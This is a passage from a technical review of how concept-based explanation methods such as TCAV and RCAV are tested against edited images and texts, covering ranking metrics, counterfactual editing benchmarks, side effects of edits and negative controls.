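The direction of the step matters when the network is already confident. Suppose a two-class network gives a zebra photo log-odds of 4, a probability of 0.982, and a step along the "striped" CAV changes the log-odds by 2. A step forward raises the probability by 0.016, while a step backward lowers it by 0.101, more than six times as much. The backward step is the better test of whether the prediction depends on the stripes in the picture. A forward step suits questions about adding to an image, such as when a doctor wonders how a higher-contrast scanner would have changed the result.

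Schrouff and colleagues tried ICS on the coloured bars, with a network that had learned orientation from data in which colour was irrelevant. TCAV rated colour as significant in two of the three layers. On four example images, ICS gave colour a score near zero and orientation a score of about 0.5 for vertical bars and −0.5 for horizontal ones. These ICS scores are correct, but four images are only weak evidence that the method works.

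### Measures of agreement

Pfau and colleagues compare the two lists in several ways. The simplest is to take every pair of images and ask whether the method puts them in the right order. With $n$ images, the pairwise ordering accuracy is

$$P = \frac{1}{\binom{n}{2}} \sum_{i<j} \mathbb{1}\Big[\, s(x_i) \ge s(x_j) \iff \tilde{s}(x_i) \ge \tilde{s}(x_j) \,\Big].$$

Guessing gives a $P$ of about 50%. Kendall's $\tau$ is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. Without ties, $\tau = 2P - 1$, so it runs from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for a perfect one.

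Suppose there are four images:

| Image | True change | Method's score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.02 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.4 |
| D | 0.20 | 0.9 |

The method orders five of the six pairs correctly and reverses only A and B, so $P$ is 5/6, or 83%, and $\tau$ is 0.67.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, requires each image to be labeled positive or negative, so the experimenter picks a threshold and counts an image as positive if its true change exceeds it. AUROC is then the chance that a randomly chosen positive has a higher score than a randomly chosen negative, with 0.5 for guessing. If only D counts as positive, AUROC is a perfect 1, because D has the highest score. The method wrongly ranks A above B, but this doesn't affect AUROC because both are negatives. If the experimenter lowers the threshold so that B, C and D are all positive, the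 negative image A outranks one of the three, and AUROC drops to 0.67 even though the method's scores haven't changed.

AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve. If a user flags images one at a time, starting with the highest score, precision is the share of flagged images that are positives, and recall is the share of all positives flagged so far. AUPRC averages the precision as recall goes from 0 to 1. Here, the user flags D, C, A and B in that order. If B, C and D are the positives, the precision on reaching each one is 1, 1 and 3/4, which averages 0.92.

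AUPRC has a different chance level from AUROC, so this value can't be compared directly with the AUROC of 0.67, even though it is much higher. If the scores are random, the flagged images contain the same share of positives as the whole collection, however many the user flags. Chance AUPRC therefore equals the share of positives, which readers need to know to interpret an AUPRC. That share is 0.75 for a large collection with the same mix as this one.

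AUROC and AUPRC suit a user who has to accept or reject each prediction, such as a doctor who wants to discard predictions that depend too much on contrast. $P$ and $\tau$ suit a user with no fixed threshold, who might want to search a batch for the images whose predictions are most sensitive to stripes.

All four measures depend only on the order of the scores. Multiplying every score by 1,000 would leave the measures unchanged, so a method could do perfectly on them and still exaggerate the effect of a concept that hardly matters. Pfau and colleagues partly address this by plotting RCAV's scores against the true changes. The fitted line passes through or near zero, so a score of zero tends to correspond to no effect.

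The threshold is also a problem because Pfau and colleagues define it on the signed change. An image whose score moves strongly in the opposite direction therefore falls in the same group as one whose score doesn't change. For a decision about trust, both large rises and large falls should probably count as positive.

### RCAV and TCAV on single images

Pfau and colleagues trained Inception-v3, a standard image network, on each dataset. For Fashion-MNIST they added mixup, which trains the network on blends of two images and encourages its output to change linearly between them. This should help any method that represents a concept as a direction. They counted the top quarter of the true changes as positive, so chance AUPRC is 0.25 throughout. The second column lists Inception-v3's layers from early to late.

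| Dataset | Layer | $P$, RCAV | $P$, TCAV | AUPRC, RCAV | AUPRC, TCAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | main result | 64% | 53% | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| CAMELYON16 | Conv2d 3b (main result) | 92% | 45% | 0.89 | 0.27 |
| CAMELYON16 | Mixed 5c | 89% | 68% | 0.86 | 0.31 |
| CAMELYON16 | Mixed 6d | 83% | 69% | 0.77 | 0.34 |
| CAMELYON16 | Mixed 7b | 91% | 70% | 0.83 | 0.37 |

Pfau and colleagues conclude that TCAV explanations "perform no better than random". In the main results, TCAV's AUPRC of 0.27 on CAMELYON16 is close to chance, and its $\tau$ of −0.09 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. RCAV's $\tau$ is 0.85.

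The main CAMELYON16 result understates how well TCAV performs in general, because it comes from the layer where TCAV did worst. At the other three layers, TCAV ordered 68% to 70% of the pairs correctly, which is clearly better than guessing. RCAV was still 14 to 21 percentage points ahead at those layers, so it led at every layer, though the size of its lead varied.

TCAV was also designed to score whole classes rather than single predictions. The comparison gives a good reason not to use the raw slope to explain a single prediction, but it doesn't bear directly on TCAV's class scores.

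A high AUPRC can be worse than chance, because the chance level equals the share of changes counted as positive. When Pfau and colleagues counted the top 95% of the changes in CAMELYON16 as positive, TCAV's AUPRC was 0.84, below the chance level of 0.95, and its AUROC was only 0.35. With the top 5% as positives, TCAV's AUPRC was 0.07, just above the chance level of 0.05. RCAV's AUPRC was 0.99 and 0.90 in the same two tests, and the 0.90 is much more impressive because chance was only 0.05.

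### What explains the gap

Pfau and colleagues attribute TCAV's failure to its straight-line approximation, which they suspect breaks down even for such small edits. Their own results for different step sizes suggest that this is at most part of the story. On the CAMELYON16 layer where TCAV did worst, they varied RCAV's step $\alpha$:

| Step $\alpha$ | Average RCAV score | $P$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00002 | 81% |
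| 1 | 0.0002 | 88% |
| 10 | 0.002 | 94% |
| 100 | 0.03 | 91% |

Up to a step of 10, the average score grows in proportion to the step, as it would if the output changed linearly. RCAV with a step of 0.1 is therefore practically a slope multiplied by 0.1, yet it ordered 81% of the pairs correctly, compared with TCAV's 45%. A longer step helps, but most of RCAV's advantage over TCAV must come from something other than avoiding slopes.

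One possible explanation is that the methods measure changes in different quantities. Kim and colleagues define TCAV using the slope of the logit, while the true changes here are in probability. In a two-class network, a small change $\Delta z$ in the log-odds changes the probability by about $p(1-p)\,\Delta z$. The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 for an image with a predicted probability of $p = 0.5$ and 0.0099 for one with $p = 0.99$. Two images with the same slope in log-odds can therefore differ about 25-fold in their true change. RCAV subtracts probabilities, so it includes this factor. At one point, Pfau and colleagues describe TCAV's image score as a cosine similarity, which would also discard the length of the gradient.

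Comparing RCAV with the slope of the probability would show how much the step itself contributes. Another useful test would be how well the network's confidence alone orders the images. If a contrast change shifts the log-odds of every image by roughly the same amount, $p(1-p)$ gives nearly the right order without any concept vector. Pfau and colleagues found that RCAV's $\tau$ was significant compared with directions from shuffled labels, which is evidence that the contrast direction matters, but a confidence-only baseline would have been a more direct check.

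The choice of step seems less of a worry. A user without edited images can't tune $\alpha$ against ground truth, so Pfau and colleagues suggest choosing a value that puts the scores between about 0.001 and 0.1, as in the benchmarks. Values of $\alpha$ from 1 to 100 worked reasonably well on CAMELYON16.

The choice of layer is a bigger problem. On Fashion-MNIST, RCAV worked best at two layers, Mixed 6a and 6b, and found nothing at the others. Even the main result of 64% corresponds to a $\tau$ of only 0.28. A user without edited images can't tell which layers work. Pfau and colleagues recommend testing several layers and preferring those with accurate CAVs, but Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that an accurate CAV may have learned the concept's usual surroundings.

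*Why Fake?* (2026), a study of deepfake detectors, uses RCAV's score in an experiment that adds or removes concepts to see whether the detector's classification flips. These interventions appear to change the strength of a concept inside the detector, so they test how the detector's internal concepts affect its output but don't test RCAV against edited images.

### Does an edit move every image the same way?

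A CAV is a single direction. If raising the contrast moves one image's activations north and another's east, no CAV can represent contrast for both, however the analyst finds it. Pfau and colleagues checked for this by comparing the activations of each image with those of its edit. They put the differences into a matrix with one row per image:

$$D_l = \begin{bmatrix} f_l(x_1) - f_l(x_1') \\ \vdots \\ f_l(x_n) - f_l(x_n') \end{bmatrix}.$$

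A singular value decomposition finds the direction that best fits these rows. Projecting each row onto that direction gives the best rank-one approximation, $D_{l,1}$. If an edit moves two images by $(2, 0)$ and $(3, 0)$, one direction fits both exactly. If it moves them by $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, the best direction accounts for only half of the total squared length.

Rank-one accuracy for the same four layers, from early to late, was 50%, 37%, 80% and 84% on CAMELYON16 and 24%, 40%, 40% and 44% on Fashion-MNIST. Pfau and colleagues infer that the network encodes contrast more linearly than texture, and that this explains RCAV's weaker results on Fashion-MNIST.

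The paper's printed formula for accuracy, $r = \lVert D_l - D_{l,1}\rVert / \lVert D_l\rVert$, measures the part that the single direction fails to capture, so lower values would be better. The discussion, however, treats higher values as better. The paper presumably reports the captured part and prints the formula for the remainder. If the reported values were in fact computed with the printed formula, the conclusion reverses, because contrast would then be the less linear concept at three of the four layers.

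Even on the favourable reading, the check doesn't predict well where RCAV works. At Mixed 5c, the accuracy is slightly lower for CAMELYON16 (37%) than for Fashion-MNIST (40%), yet RCAV ordered 89% of the CAMELYON16 pairs correctly at that layer and found nothing on Fashion-MNIST.

The mismatch makes sense because the matrix includes all the movement an edit causes, much of which may not affect the output. For example, Sixt and colleagues' new backgrounds moved the features a long way, but almost at right angles to the classifier's weights. $P$ also requires only the right order, and an approximate direction may be enough for that. A low rank-one accuracy is therefore a warning sign, but not a strict upper limit on $P$.

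The check is also too lenient when an edit moves images in opposite directions. If the edit moves one image by $(1, 0)$ and another by $(-1, 0)$, a single line fits both shifts perfectly, but RCAV would still fail on one of them because it moves every image in the same direction.

In *Do vision models know that three is three?*, Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026) use a measure that takes the sign into account. For a change such as "clean to dirty", they compute the cosine of the angle between each pair's movement and the average movement of all the other pairs. A mean cosine of 1 means that all pairs move in the same direction, and 0 means that they share no common direction. They also test whether the direction from one type of image, such as carpets, fits another type, such as kitchens.

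The tests covered 46 networks and ten kinds of concept, including number, age and cleanliness. Within one type of image, the pairs shared a statistically significant direction in 99.1% of the tests. Across types, they did so in only 52.2%. For example, a network trained on labelled photographs had a fairly consistent direction for going from two to three handwritten digits (a cosine of 0.45) and another for two to three raised fingers (0.59). But in 8 of the 12 comparisons between types of image, its direction for "two to three" was no better than chance. The direction in CLIP, a network trained on images with captions, was better than chance in all 12.

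The rate at which directions carried over varied widely with the kind of concept. It was 99.3% for "dog to horse", where the types were styles such as photographs and sketches, 94.6% for "young to old", and 18.3% for "dry to wet". A "striped" CAV built from pictures of fabric may therefore describe stripes on fabric accurately but be of little use for zebras.

These figures need some care because the threshold for "significant" is low, and even within one type many of the cosines were between 0.3 and 0.7. Sonthalia and colleagues made the pairs by matching each clean carpet with the dirty carpet whose activations were closest, rather than by editing images, and assumed that the two were otherwise similar. They looked only at each network's final features, and earlier layers may behave differently.

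### Checking the direction of a CAV

Even when an edit has a consistent direction, a linear classifier may not find it. *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer et al., 2022) explains why. Suppose a layer has two neurons. Adding a timestamp to the corner of a picture raises neuron A by 1 and doesn't change neuron B, so the true direction of "timestamp" is $(1, 0)$. Changes in brightness shift both neurons by the same random amount. A classifier detects timestamps best by computing A − B, which cancels the effect of brightness, so its weights point along $(1, -1)$. The classifier is very accurate, but its CAV is 45 degrees from the true direction. A step along this CAV lowers neuron B, although adding a timestamp doesn't. If the network's output depends on B, the resulting score is wrong.

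One proposal is to use the difference between the average activations on images with and without the concept. In the example, the brightness averages out and leaves $(1, 0)$. This works only if the unrelated features average out. If all the pictures with timestamps were dark, the difference would include the darkness.

To test this, Pahde and colleagues made pairs of images with and without a concept in three datasets. They added timestamps to photographs of skin lesions, brightened X-rays of children's hands, and changed the parts of the birds in FunnyBirds. The change in activations within each pair gives the true direction for that image, and they averaged the cosine between this direction and the CAV. In VGG16, an older image network, the difference of averages was closer to the true direction than the classifiers' CAVs were at all 13 convolutional layers on all three datasets. The classifiers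 were better at detecting whether the concept was present. Rescaling the activations beforehand brought the classifiers' CAVs closer to the true direction, but the difference of averages was still closer.

This experiment shows that a CAV can detect a concept accurately and still be a poor guide to what would happen if the concept changed. Analysts often conflate these two properties, and TCAV and RCAV both depend on the second. Pfau and colleagues took their direction from a classifier, so RCAV might also improve if it used the difference of averages instead.

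Pahde and colleagues also tested how the choice of CAV affects TCAV scores. They trained networks on ten bird classes, each defined by a single part, with the other parts random, so the networks had to use the defining part. Its TCAV score should then be far from the neutral 0.5. CAVs computed as a difference of averages gave the most extreme score possible for VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, while CAVs from classifiers gave less extreme scores. For ResNet18, every kind of CAV gave the most extreme score. However, they tested only parts that mattered and measured only the distance from 0.5, so a method that always gave extreme scores would have passed. Their evidence on false positives comes from a two-dimensional simulation, in which the classifier's CAV made an irrelevant concept look important or not depending on the angle of the noise.

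### Average effects over a whole class

Edited pairs can also test TCAV at the job it was designed for. Goyal and colleagues average the differences over many images and call the result the causal concept effect (CaCE):

$$\mathrm{CaCE}(C, f) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(I) \mid do(C=1)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[f(I) \mid do(C=0)\big].$$

The notation $do(C=1)$ means that the experimenter puts the concept into the image $I$ rather than selecting images that already have it. Besides the coloured bars, Goyal and colleagues used photographs of bathrooms and showers with an object pasted in. They chose bathrooms and showers because the two classes are easy to confuse. When the classes were easy to tell apart, the networks tended to ignore the object and its true effect was zero. Each row below is a separate network.

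| Cue | Share of the two classes with the cue | True effect | TCAV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red bar | 60% and 40% | 0.00 | 0.76 |
| Red bar | 99% and 50% | 0.39 | 0.96 |
| Red bar | 98% and 2% | 0.47 | 0.96 |
| Red bar | 99% and 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| Pasted object | 60% and 40% | 0.13 | 0.72 |
| Pasted object | 99% and 50% | 0.33 | 0.94 |
| Pasted object | 95% and 5% | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| Pasted object | 99% and 1% | 0.69 | 1.00 |

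TCAV is neutral at 0.5, while the true effect is neutral at 0. The top row is a false positive. The network ignored colour completely, but a mild 60–40 imbalance in the training data was enough to produce a TCAV score of 0.76.

The order of the scores, however, is nearly perfect. For the pasted object, TCAV ranks the four networks exactly as the true effects do, so $P$ would be 100%. For the bars, it orders every pair correctly except for one tie. This is probably because TCAV scores depend on the correlation between cue and class, and networks trained on a stronger correlation also rely more on the cue. An experimenter who looked only at $P$ or $\tau$ would have rated TCAV as excellent and missed the false positive. This is a strong argument for reporting the error in the size of the scores as well as their order, and for including concepts that have no effect.

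### The same test with edited texts

Much of the later work that scores concept-based methods against paired edits uses text, where changing one property is easier. Abraham and colleagues (2022), in *CEBaB*, had people rewrite restaurant reviews so that one aspect changed, such as the opinion of the food. They then scored several explanation methods against the resulting change in a classifier's output. A naive baseline that approximated the edited review by sampling other reviews performed best overall.

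*LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) replaced the human editors with a language model. The team defined a causal model for each of three tasks: predicting violence against nurses from interviews, diagnosing a disease from forum posts, and rating job applicants from personal statements. To create a pair, they changed one concept, used the causal model to work out what else would change, and had GPT-4o write the new text with the same template and fictional author. They tested eight explanation methods and five language models on the resulting set of about 3,200 pairs.

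Their main measure, order-faithfulness, resembles $P$, but it ranks the effects of two changes to one text, say in race or in education, on each class, whereas $P$ ranks two images by their sensitivity to one concept. A method could do well on one measure and badly on the other. A user choosing the most suspicious predictions in a batch needs $P$, while a rejected applicant who asks what counted most needs order-faithfulness. Toker and colleagues also report the error in the size of the effects, which $P$ does not measure.

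The best method scored 0.74 on order-faithfulness, where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0.5. This method finds a real text that has the changed concept and is otherwise as similar as possible to the original, then takes the difference between the model's outputs for the two texts. Toker and colleagues tested ConceptShap, a descendant of TCAV, only on its ranking of concepts for a whole dataset. In each of the two examples they list, it found one of the three most important concepts.

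Asking a language model to write the edited text scored only 0.49, although the same approach had beaten the search for similar texts on the restaurant reviews. Toker and colleagues suggest that language models are good at imitating how a person edits a short review, which is what the earlier benchmark rewarded. In their own data, changing an applicant's gender can also change the person's education and work experience, because the causal model links them. The true effect of "gender" therefore includes the effects of those other changes. This follows Judea Pearl's definition of a counterfactual, which holds only the background factors fixed, here the template, the fictional author and some random noise. The image edits in the earlier tests are meant to hold every other concept fixed as well. The ranking of methods therefore depends partly on what the experimenter allows an edit to change.

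## When an edit changes more than the intended concept

An edited image provides valid ground truth for testing an explanation only if the edit changed the named concept and nothing else that the model responds to. If something else changed too, the experimenter may mistake its effect for the concept's and mark a correct explanation as wrong.

An unintended change is harmless if it doesn't affect the model's output, so the same edit can be valid for one network and misleading for another. Suppose an edit darkens a dog's fur and also rearranges a few leaves behind the dog. The change in a classifier's output correctly measures the effect of fur color only if the classifier doesn't use the leaves.

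### How edits go wrong

An edit can change another attribute as a side effect. Hospitals often treat a collapsed lung, or pneumothorax, by inserting a drain, so the two tend to appear together in X-rays. In *RadEdit*, Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues (2023) trained an image generator on chest X-rays. They warn that using it to remove the pneumothorax might also remove the drain, because the generator had learned the correlation.

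Suppose a classifier's log-odds for pneumothorax are −2, plus 0.5 if the lung has collapsed and 3 if there is a chest drain. An X-ray with both gets a pneumothorax probability of 0.82. Removing only the collapse lowers this to 0.73, while removing the drain as well lowers it to 0.12. An experimenter who overlooked the missing drain would measure the effect of the collapse as −0.70 instead of −0.09, and would wrongly conclude that the classifier relies on the right evidence.

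Concept-based methods can confuse the same concepts as the edit does. For example, a CAV for "collapsed lung" can also pick up the drains that usually accompany it. If the edit changes the drains too, the method's score will agree with the measured change, and the method will look accurate even though both include the effect of the drains.

An edit can also produce an image unlike any in the model's training data. Pérez-García and colleagues tested an earlier editing method that changes only a marked region. They found that it could leave sharp breaks at the region's border when they added diseased tissue that should have covered part of the lung's edge. Real X-rays have no such breaks, so the classifier's output may change because of the break rather than the disease.

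Sometimes the intended concept never appears in the edited image. In *SUB*, Bader, Girrbach and colleagues (2025) asked the image generator FLUX for a blue jay with a yellow crown and got an ordinary blue jay with a blue crown. An experimenter who assumed the edit had worked would measure almost no change and conclude that crown colour doesn't affect the model's output.

### Editing with image generators

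Most current image editors use diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images. To make a new picture, a diffusion model starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step, guided by a text prompt. To edit an existing photograph, several methods first find the noise from which the model would regenerate that photograph, then run the steps from that noise with a different prompt.

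The prompt describes the whole image, so it is hard to restrict the change to one part. Pérez-García and colleagues therefore added two masks. The generator follows the prompt strongly inside the "edit" mask, and the method restores the original content inside the "keep" mask after every step. Elsewhere, the generator can adjust the image without a prompt so that the edited part blends in. Putting the drain inside the "keep" mask let them remove only the collapsed lung (pneumothorax). The classifier they tested still classified the image as showing a pneumothorax, because it had been detecting drains.

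The masks work only if the correlated features are mostly in different parts of the image, as Pérez-García and colleagues acknowledge. For example, the masks can't separate the colour of a wing from its pattern.

By 2025, experimenters could also use general-purpose editors that follow written instructions. *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations* (2025) tests models that answer questions about images and explain their answers in words. The researchers extracted the visual concepts from an explanation, used an editor to change them in the image, and checked whether the model's new responses were consistent with its original explanation. They tried two editors, FLUX.1 Kontext Max and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, and suggest that the choice may matter little once an editor is competent enough. But two editors can share a weakness, so similar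 results don't prove that the edits changed only the intended concepts.

### Substituting one attribute of a bird

Bader and colleagues tested whether concept bottleneck models detect concepts in the image or merely predict the ones associated with each species. Their benchmark, SUB, contains 38,400 synthetic images, each showing a familiar bird with one unfamiliar attribute. They started with 33 species and 45 concepts from CUB-200 and discarded unreliable combinations. This left 768 pairs of a species and a new attribute, covering 32 of the concepts, with 50 images per pair.

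To get a blue jay with a yellow crown, they ran two denoising processes in parallel. One had a prompt for the blue jay with a yellow crown, and the other a prompt for just "a bird" with a yellow crown. The second prompt is easier because the generator has no strong association between "bird" and a blue crown. Both processes start from the same noise. At each step, the generator predicts the noise in each picture, and the method combines the two predictions $\epsilon^{(1)}$ and $\epsilon^{(2)}$ element by element:

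$$\mu_i = \begin{cases} \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\epsilon^{(1)}_i + \epsilon^{(2)}_i\big) & \text{if } |\epsilon^{(1)}_i - \epsilon^{(2)}_i| \text{ is within the lowest share } \eta \text{ of differences} \\[2pt] \epsilon^{(1)}_i & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The other picture gets the same treatment with the roles reversed. At first $\eta$ is 1, so the method averages everything and the two pictures stay identical, with a layout that is a compromise between the prompts. Then $\eta$ falls towards 0, and each picture develops according to its own prompt. The blue jay keeps the yellow crown from the shared phase but regains the rest of its usual appearance. Bader and colleagues discard the other picture.

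The full averaging lasts for about the first 10% of the process for colours and shapes, and about the first 40% for patterns, which were the hardest to substitute. Patterns and shapes also needed a specific guide species, such as a song sparrow for a cone-shaped beak.

The table gives the results for several models trained on labels that are the same for every bird of a species. The last column averages the other two, and any model that guesses or always gives the same answer scores about 50% on that average.

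| Model | Detects the new attribute | Does not report the old one | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck, stages trained separately | 40.8% | 51.6% | 46% |
| Concept bottleneck, stages trained together | 34.3% | 54.0% | 44% |
| Separate network for each concept | 0.4% | 100.0% | 50% |
| Concept embedding model | 45.7% | 87.2% | 66% |
| People | 94.0% | 96.8% | 95% |

On ordinary CUB photographs, the first model got 95.9% of the same concepts right. A model can score this well by recognising the species and reporting its standard concepts. On SUB, that model reported the old attribute, which was no longer in the picture, in almost half the cases. In one example, a concept bottleneck model gave a bird with a yellow crown exactly the same concept list as a normal blue jay.

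Bader and colleagues stress that every concept bottleneck model they tested detected the new attribute less often than chance. For some of the models, this result is less bad than it sounds. A model that rarely detects any concept will score badly in the first column and well in the second, and the separate networks almost always output "absent". The concept embedding model does clearly better than guessing across both columns, but still far worse than people.

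The drop from CUB to SUB could also reflect either or both of two changes, because SUB's birds have new combinations of attributes and its images are synthetic. Testing the same models on generated birds with their normal attributes would separate the two effects. The models also often predict the attribute that was replaced, which is harder to explain by image quality and supports the conclusion that they infer concepts from the species.

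CLIP and similar networks had to pick one attribute from a group, such as all crown colours, where a random choice would be right 9.3% of the time. The best network chose the new attribute 46.8% of the time, compared with 92.4% for people. The networks also chose the old attribute two to three times as often as they would by chance.

SUB has no "before" picture of the same bird in the same pose. It can show whether a model detects a concept, but it doesn't directly give the change in output for an individual image, which a test of RCAV or TCAV needs.

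### Changing a concept by degrees

Penzel and Denzler (2026), in *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, edit one photograph many times with increasing strength. Their editor takes the original image $c_I$ and a written instruction $c_T$. At each denoising step, it combines noise predictions made with and without these inputs:

$$\bar{e} = e(\varnothing,\varnothing) + s_I\big[e(c_I,\varnothing) - e(\varnothing,\varnothing)\big] + s_T\big[e(c_I,c_T) - e(c_I,\varnothing)\big].$$

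The image guidance scale $s_I$ sets how closely the result follows the original photograph, and the text guidance scale $s_T$ sets how strongly it follows the instruction. Penzel and Denzler's printed formula swaps the image and text inputs, which doesn't fit their description of the scales. They edited a photograph of a light-furred dog with the instruction "change the fur color to black", keeping $s_I$ at 2 and raising $s_T$ from 1.05 to 14.7 in steps of 0.15. The classifier's outputs for the resulting 92 versions form a response curve.

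A curve can reveal effects that a single before-and-after pair misses. Penzel and Denzler give the example of an age classifier and a young person whose brown hair turns grey and then white. Grey hair suggests old age, but young people also dye their hair white or platinum blond. If the probability of "old" goes from 0.1 to 0.4, 0.7, 0.4 and back to 0.1, the first and last images have the same output. Comparing only those two would make hair colour seem irrelevant, although the output moved by 0.3 at every step. A curve also shows whether the output changes gradually or jumps at some point.

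They summarise the curve with the average size of its slope,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[|\nabla_X|\big] = \frac{1}{|\mathfrak{X}|}\sum_{x \in \mathfrak{X}} \big|\nabla_x F(I_x)\big|,$$

where $I_x$ is the image at edit strength $x$, $F$ is the classifier's output, and $\mathfrak{X}$ is the set of strengths. Random jitter can also make this average large. To rule it out, they shuffle the outputs along the curve 10,000 times and recompute the score. Shuffling a smooth curve usually makes it more jagged, whereas shuffling noise leaves it much as it was.

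They tried this on three classifiers for cats and dogs. One was trained on ordinary photographs, one on dark cats and light dogs, and one on light cats and dark dogs. As the light-furred dog darkened, both biased classifiers changed their prediction, while the ordinary one continued to predict "dog". But the biased classifiers scored 0.0109 and 0.0110 and the ordinary one 0.0099, so on this image the score alone would hardly have separated the biased classifiers from the ordinary one. The difference was clearer across all dark-furred cats in the test set, where the biased classifiers scored 0.0047 and 0.0031 and the ordinary one 0.0015.

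The horizontal axis of these curves shows guidance strength, which is not a measure of fur colour. Penzel and Denzler found that the same text scale darkened some animals earlier than others, and that changing the image scale moved the point at which the prediction flipped. The position of a flip therefore depends on the editor as well as the classifier. One way to reduce this problem would be to measure how dark the fur is in each version and plot the output against that.

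Some of their background edits also failed. The editor was told to darken or brighten the background and leave the fur unchanged. In one case, it barely altered the background but visibly altered the animal. In another, it changed the background correctly but replaced the animal with a different-looking one. They switched to ordinary image processing, which darkened or brightened pixels near the edge of the photograph. This assumes the animal is in the centre, and they suspect it sometimes affected the animal too, because the ordinary classifier mistook some of the altered dogs for cats.

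The shuffle test can't detect such side effects because an unwanted change may grow as smoothly with the text scale as the intended one, and the resulting curve will pass the test. Even the smallest background score for the example dog, 0.00006, was statistically significant.

Image edits don't always require a generator. In an earlier version of the paper, *Towards Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* (2025), Penzel and Denzler blended coloured patches into photographs of skin cancer. In the training data for the biased networks, half of the harmless moles had such patches. The patches scored 0.0053 for a biased ResNet18 and 0.0006 for one trained without patches.

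The CLIP test used photographs of toy animals taken from all sides as they rotated on a turntable. Each toy stayed the same across the photographs, although the lighting on it may have shifted. CLIP matched the toys to the correct descriptions best when they stood sideways and worst when they faced towards or away from the camera. Comparing only the two side views would have missed most of this effect.

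### Checking the edits

The most common check is to run an independent classifier on the edited image to see whether it now detects the intended attribute. *Benchmarking Counterfactual Image Generation* (2024) uses a separate classifier for each attribute. Bader and colleagues asked a visual question-answering model about the attribute, such as the colour of the bird's crown. They made 500 images for each of 1,485 combinations of species and attribute, discarded those for which the model answered wrongly, and kept the 50 with the highest confidence. They dropped the 44% of combinations in which fewer than 50 images passed. Without this check, many of the images used would have lacked the intended concept.

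The checking classifier may itself depend on a correlated cue. If it has learned to recognise collapsed lungs by their drains, it will accept an edit that removes the drain and leaves the lung collapsed. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025), a paper on repairing biased classifiers, addresses this by using a checking classifier trained on data without the misleading correlation. If such data are unavailable, a person can judge whether the edit changed the relevant feature.

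People can also notice side effects that an attribute classifier would miss. For SUB, people looked at 40 random images per attribute and judged whether the new attribute was present and whether the bird differed in other ways from its species. Bader and colleagues removed every attribute for which fewer than 90% of the images got a clear "yes", and also removed individual species-attribute combinations with excessive changes. By the annotators' ratings, the attribute labels that SUB shares with standard concept bottleneck training were 98.9% correct. Penzel and Denzler also inspected edits by eye. For ten dark-furred cats with confirmed colour changes, the scores were about 2.5 to 4 times as high as the averages over all dark-furred cats, which suggests that failed edits had lowered those averages. But people are unlikely to notice very small changes, such as a 3% difference in contrast.

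Another check is to send an image through the generator without changing any concept. *Benchmarking Counterfactual Image Generation* and *Causal-Adapter* (2025) both do this and measure how much the regenerated image differs from the original. This check would also help when testing explanations. If regenerating an X-ray with no edit lowers the predicted cancer probability by 0.05, and regenerating it with higher contrast lowers it by 0.06, contrast probably accounts for very little of the change.

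This null edit is not always well defined. *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025) omits it because its edits depend on guiding some attributes more strongly than others, and it is unclear which to strengthen when nothing should change. In Penzel and Denzler's formula, a text scale of 0 would come close to a null edit because the instruction then drops out, but their dog curve starts at 1.05.

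*Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference* (2024) points out that a generator gets a perfect score on the null edit if it always returns the original image. Such a generator also passes a test in which the experimenter makes an edit, reverses it and compares the result with the original. Both tests therefore need to be combined with evidence that the edit changed the intended concept.

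Two newer checks test for side effects directly. In *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026), one edit replaces seagulls with pigeons. Software outlines the region that should change, and the edit passes if there is enough change inside the outline and very little outside it. This works for edits to objects, but not for edits to contrast or lighting, which affect the whole image. *Causally Steered Diffusion for Automated Video Counterfactual Generation* (2025) has a model describe the original and edited frames, leaving out the attributes that were supposed to change, and measures how similar the two descriptions are. This can detect side effects anywhere in the image, but only if they are large enough to appear in a description.

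### The same problem in text

Text edits raise a similar question about what else has changed. *CEBaB* expanded 2,299 restaurant reviews into 15,089 texts through rewriting, and five people checked each edit. But nobody can know what the original diner would have written after a worse meal, so the rewritten review only approximates the true counterfactual. In *LIBERTy*, Toker and colleagues avoid this problem by generating both texts from a causal model. They also turn off the language model's random word choice, since otherwise the two texts could differ by chance. The pairs are then exact counterfactuals, but only within the artificial world that the causal model defines. Human judges found the texts fluent and the paired versions realistic, though a language model may still express a concept differently than a nurse or patient would.

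## Negative controls with irrelevant concepts and shuffled labels

Some concepts are hard to edit in an image, and an edit that changes something other than the intended concept can make a correct explanation look wrong. Negative controls count the findings a method reports where there should be none, and they don't require edited images.

Laboratory scientists routinely use negative controls. A technician who tests blood samples for viral DNA also runs pure water through the same procedure. If the water tests positive, something has contaminated the equipment, and the patients' positive results are unreliable. Another type of control keeps the real treatment and measures an outcome that it can't affect. If a study finds that people who had a flu vaccine break fewer bones, they were probably healthier to begin with, which casts doubt on the study's other findings.

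Concept activation vectors (CAVs) can be tested with both types of control. In a shuffled-label control, the analyst randomly reassigns the labels of red, green, blue and yellow photographs, then trains a "red" CAV on a random mix of colors. An irrelevant-concept control pairs a real concept with a class to which it is presumably irrelevant, such as texture with the great white shark. Pfau and colleagues built RCAV's significance test on shuffled labels and then used irrelevant pairs to check it. A network with random weights can also serve as a control.

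### A score for a whole class

For a single image, RCAV's score $s_{C,k,l}(x)$ is the change in the class probability after a step along the CAV. To describe a whole class, Pfau and colleagues count the images whose output does not fall:

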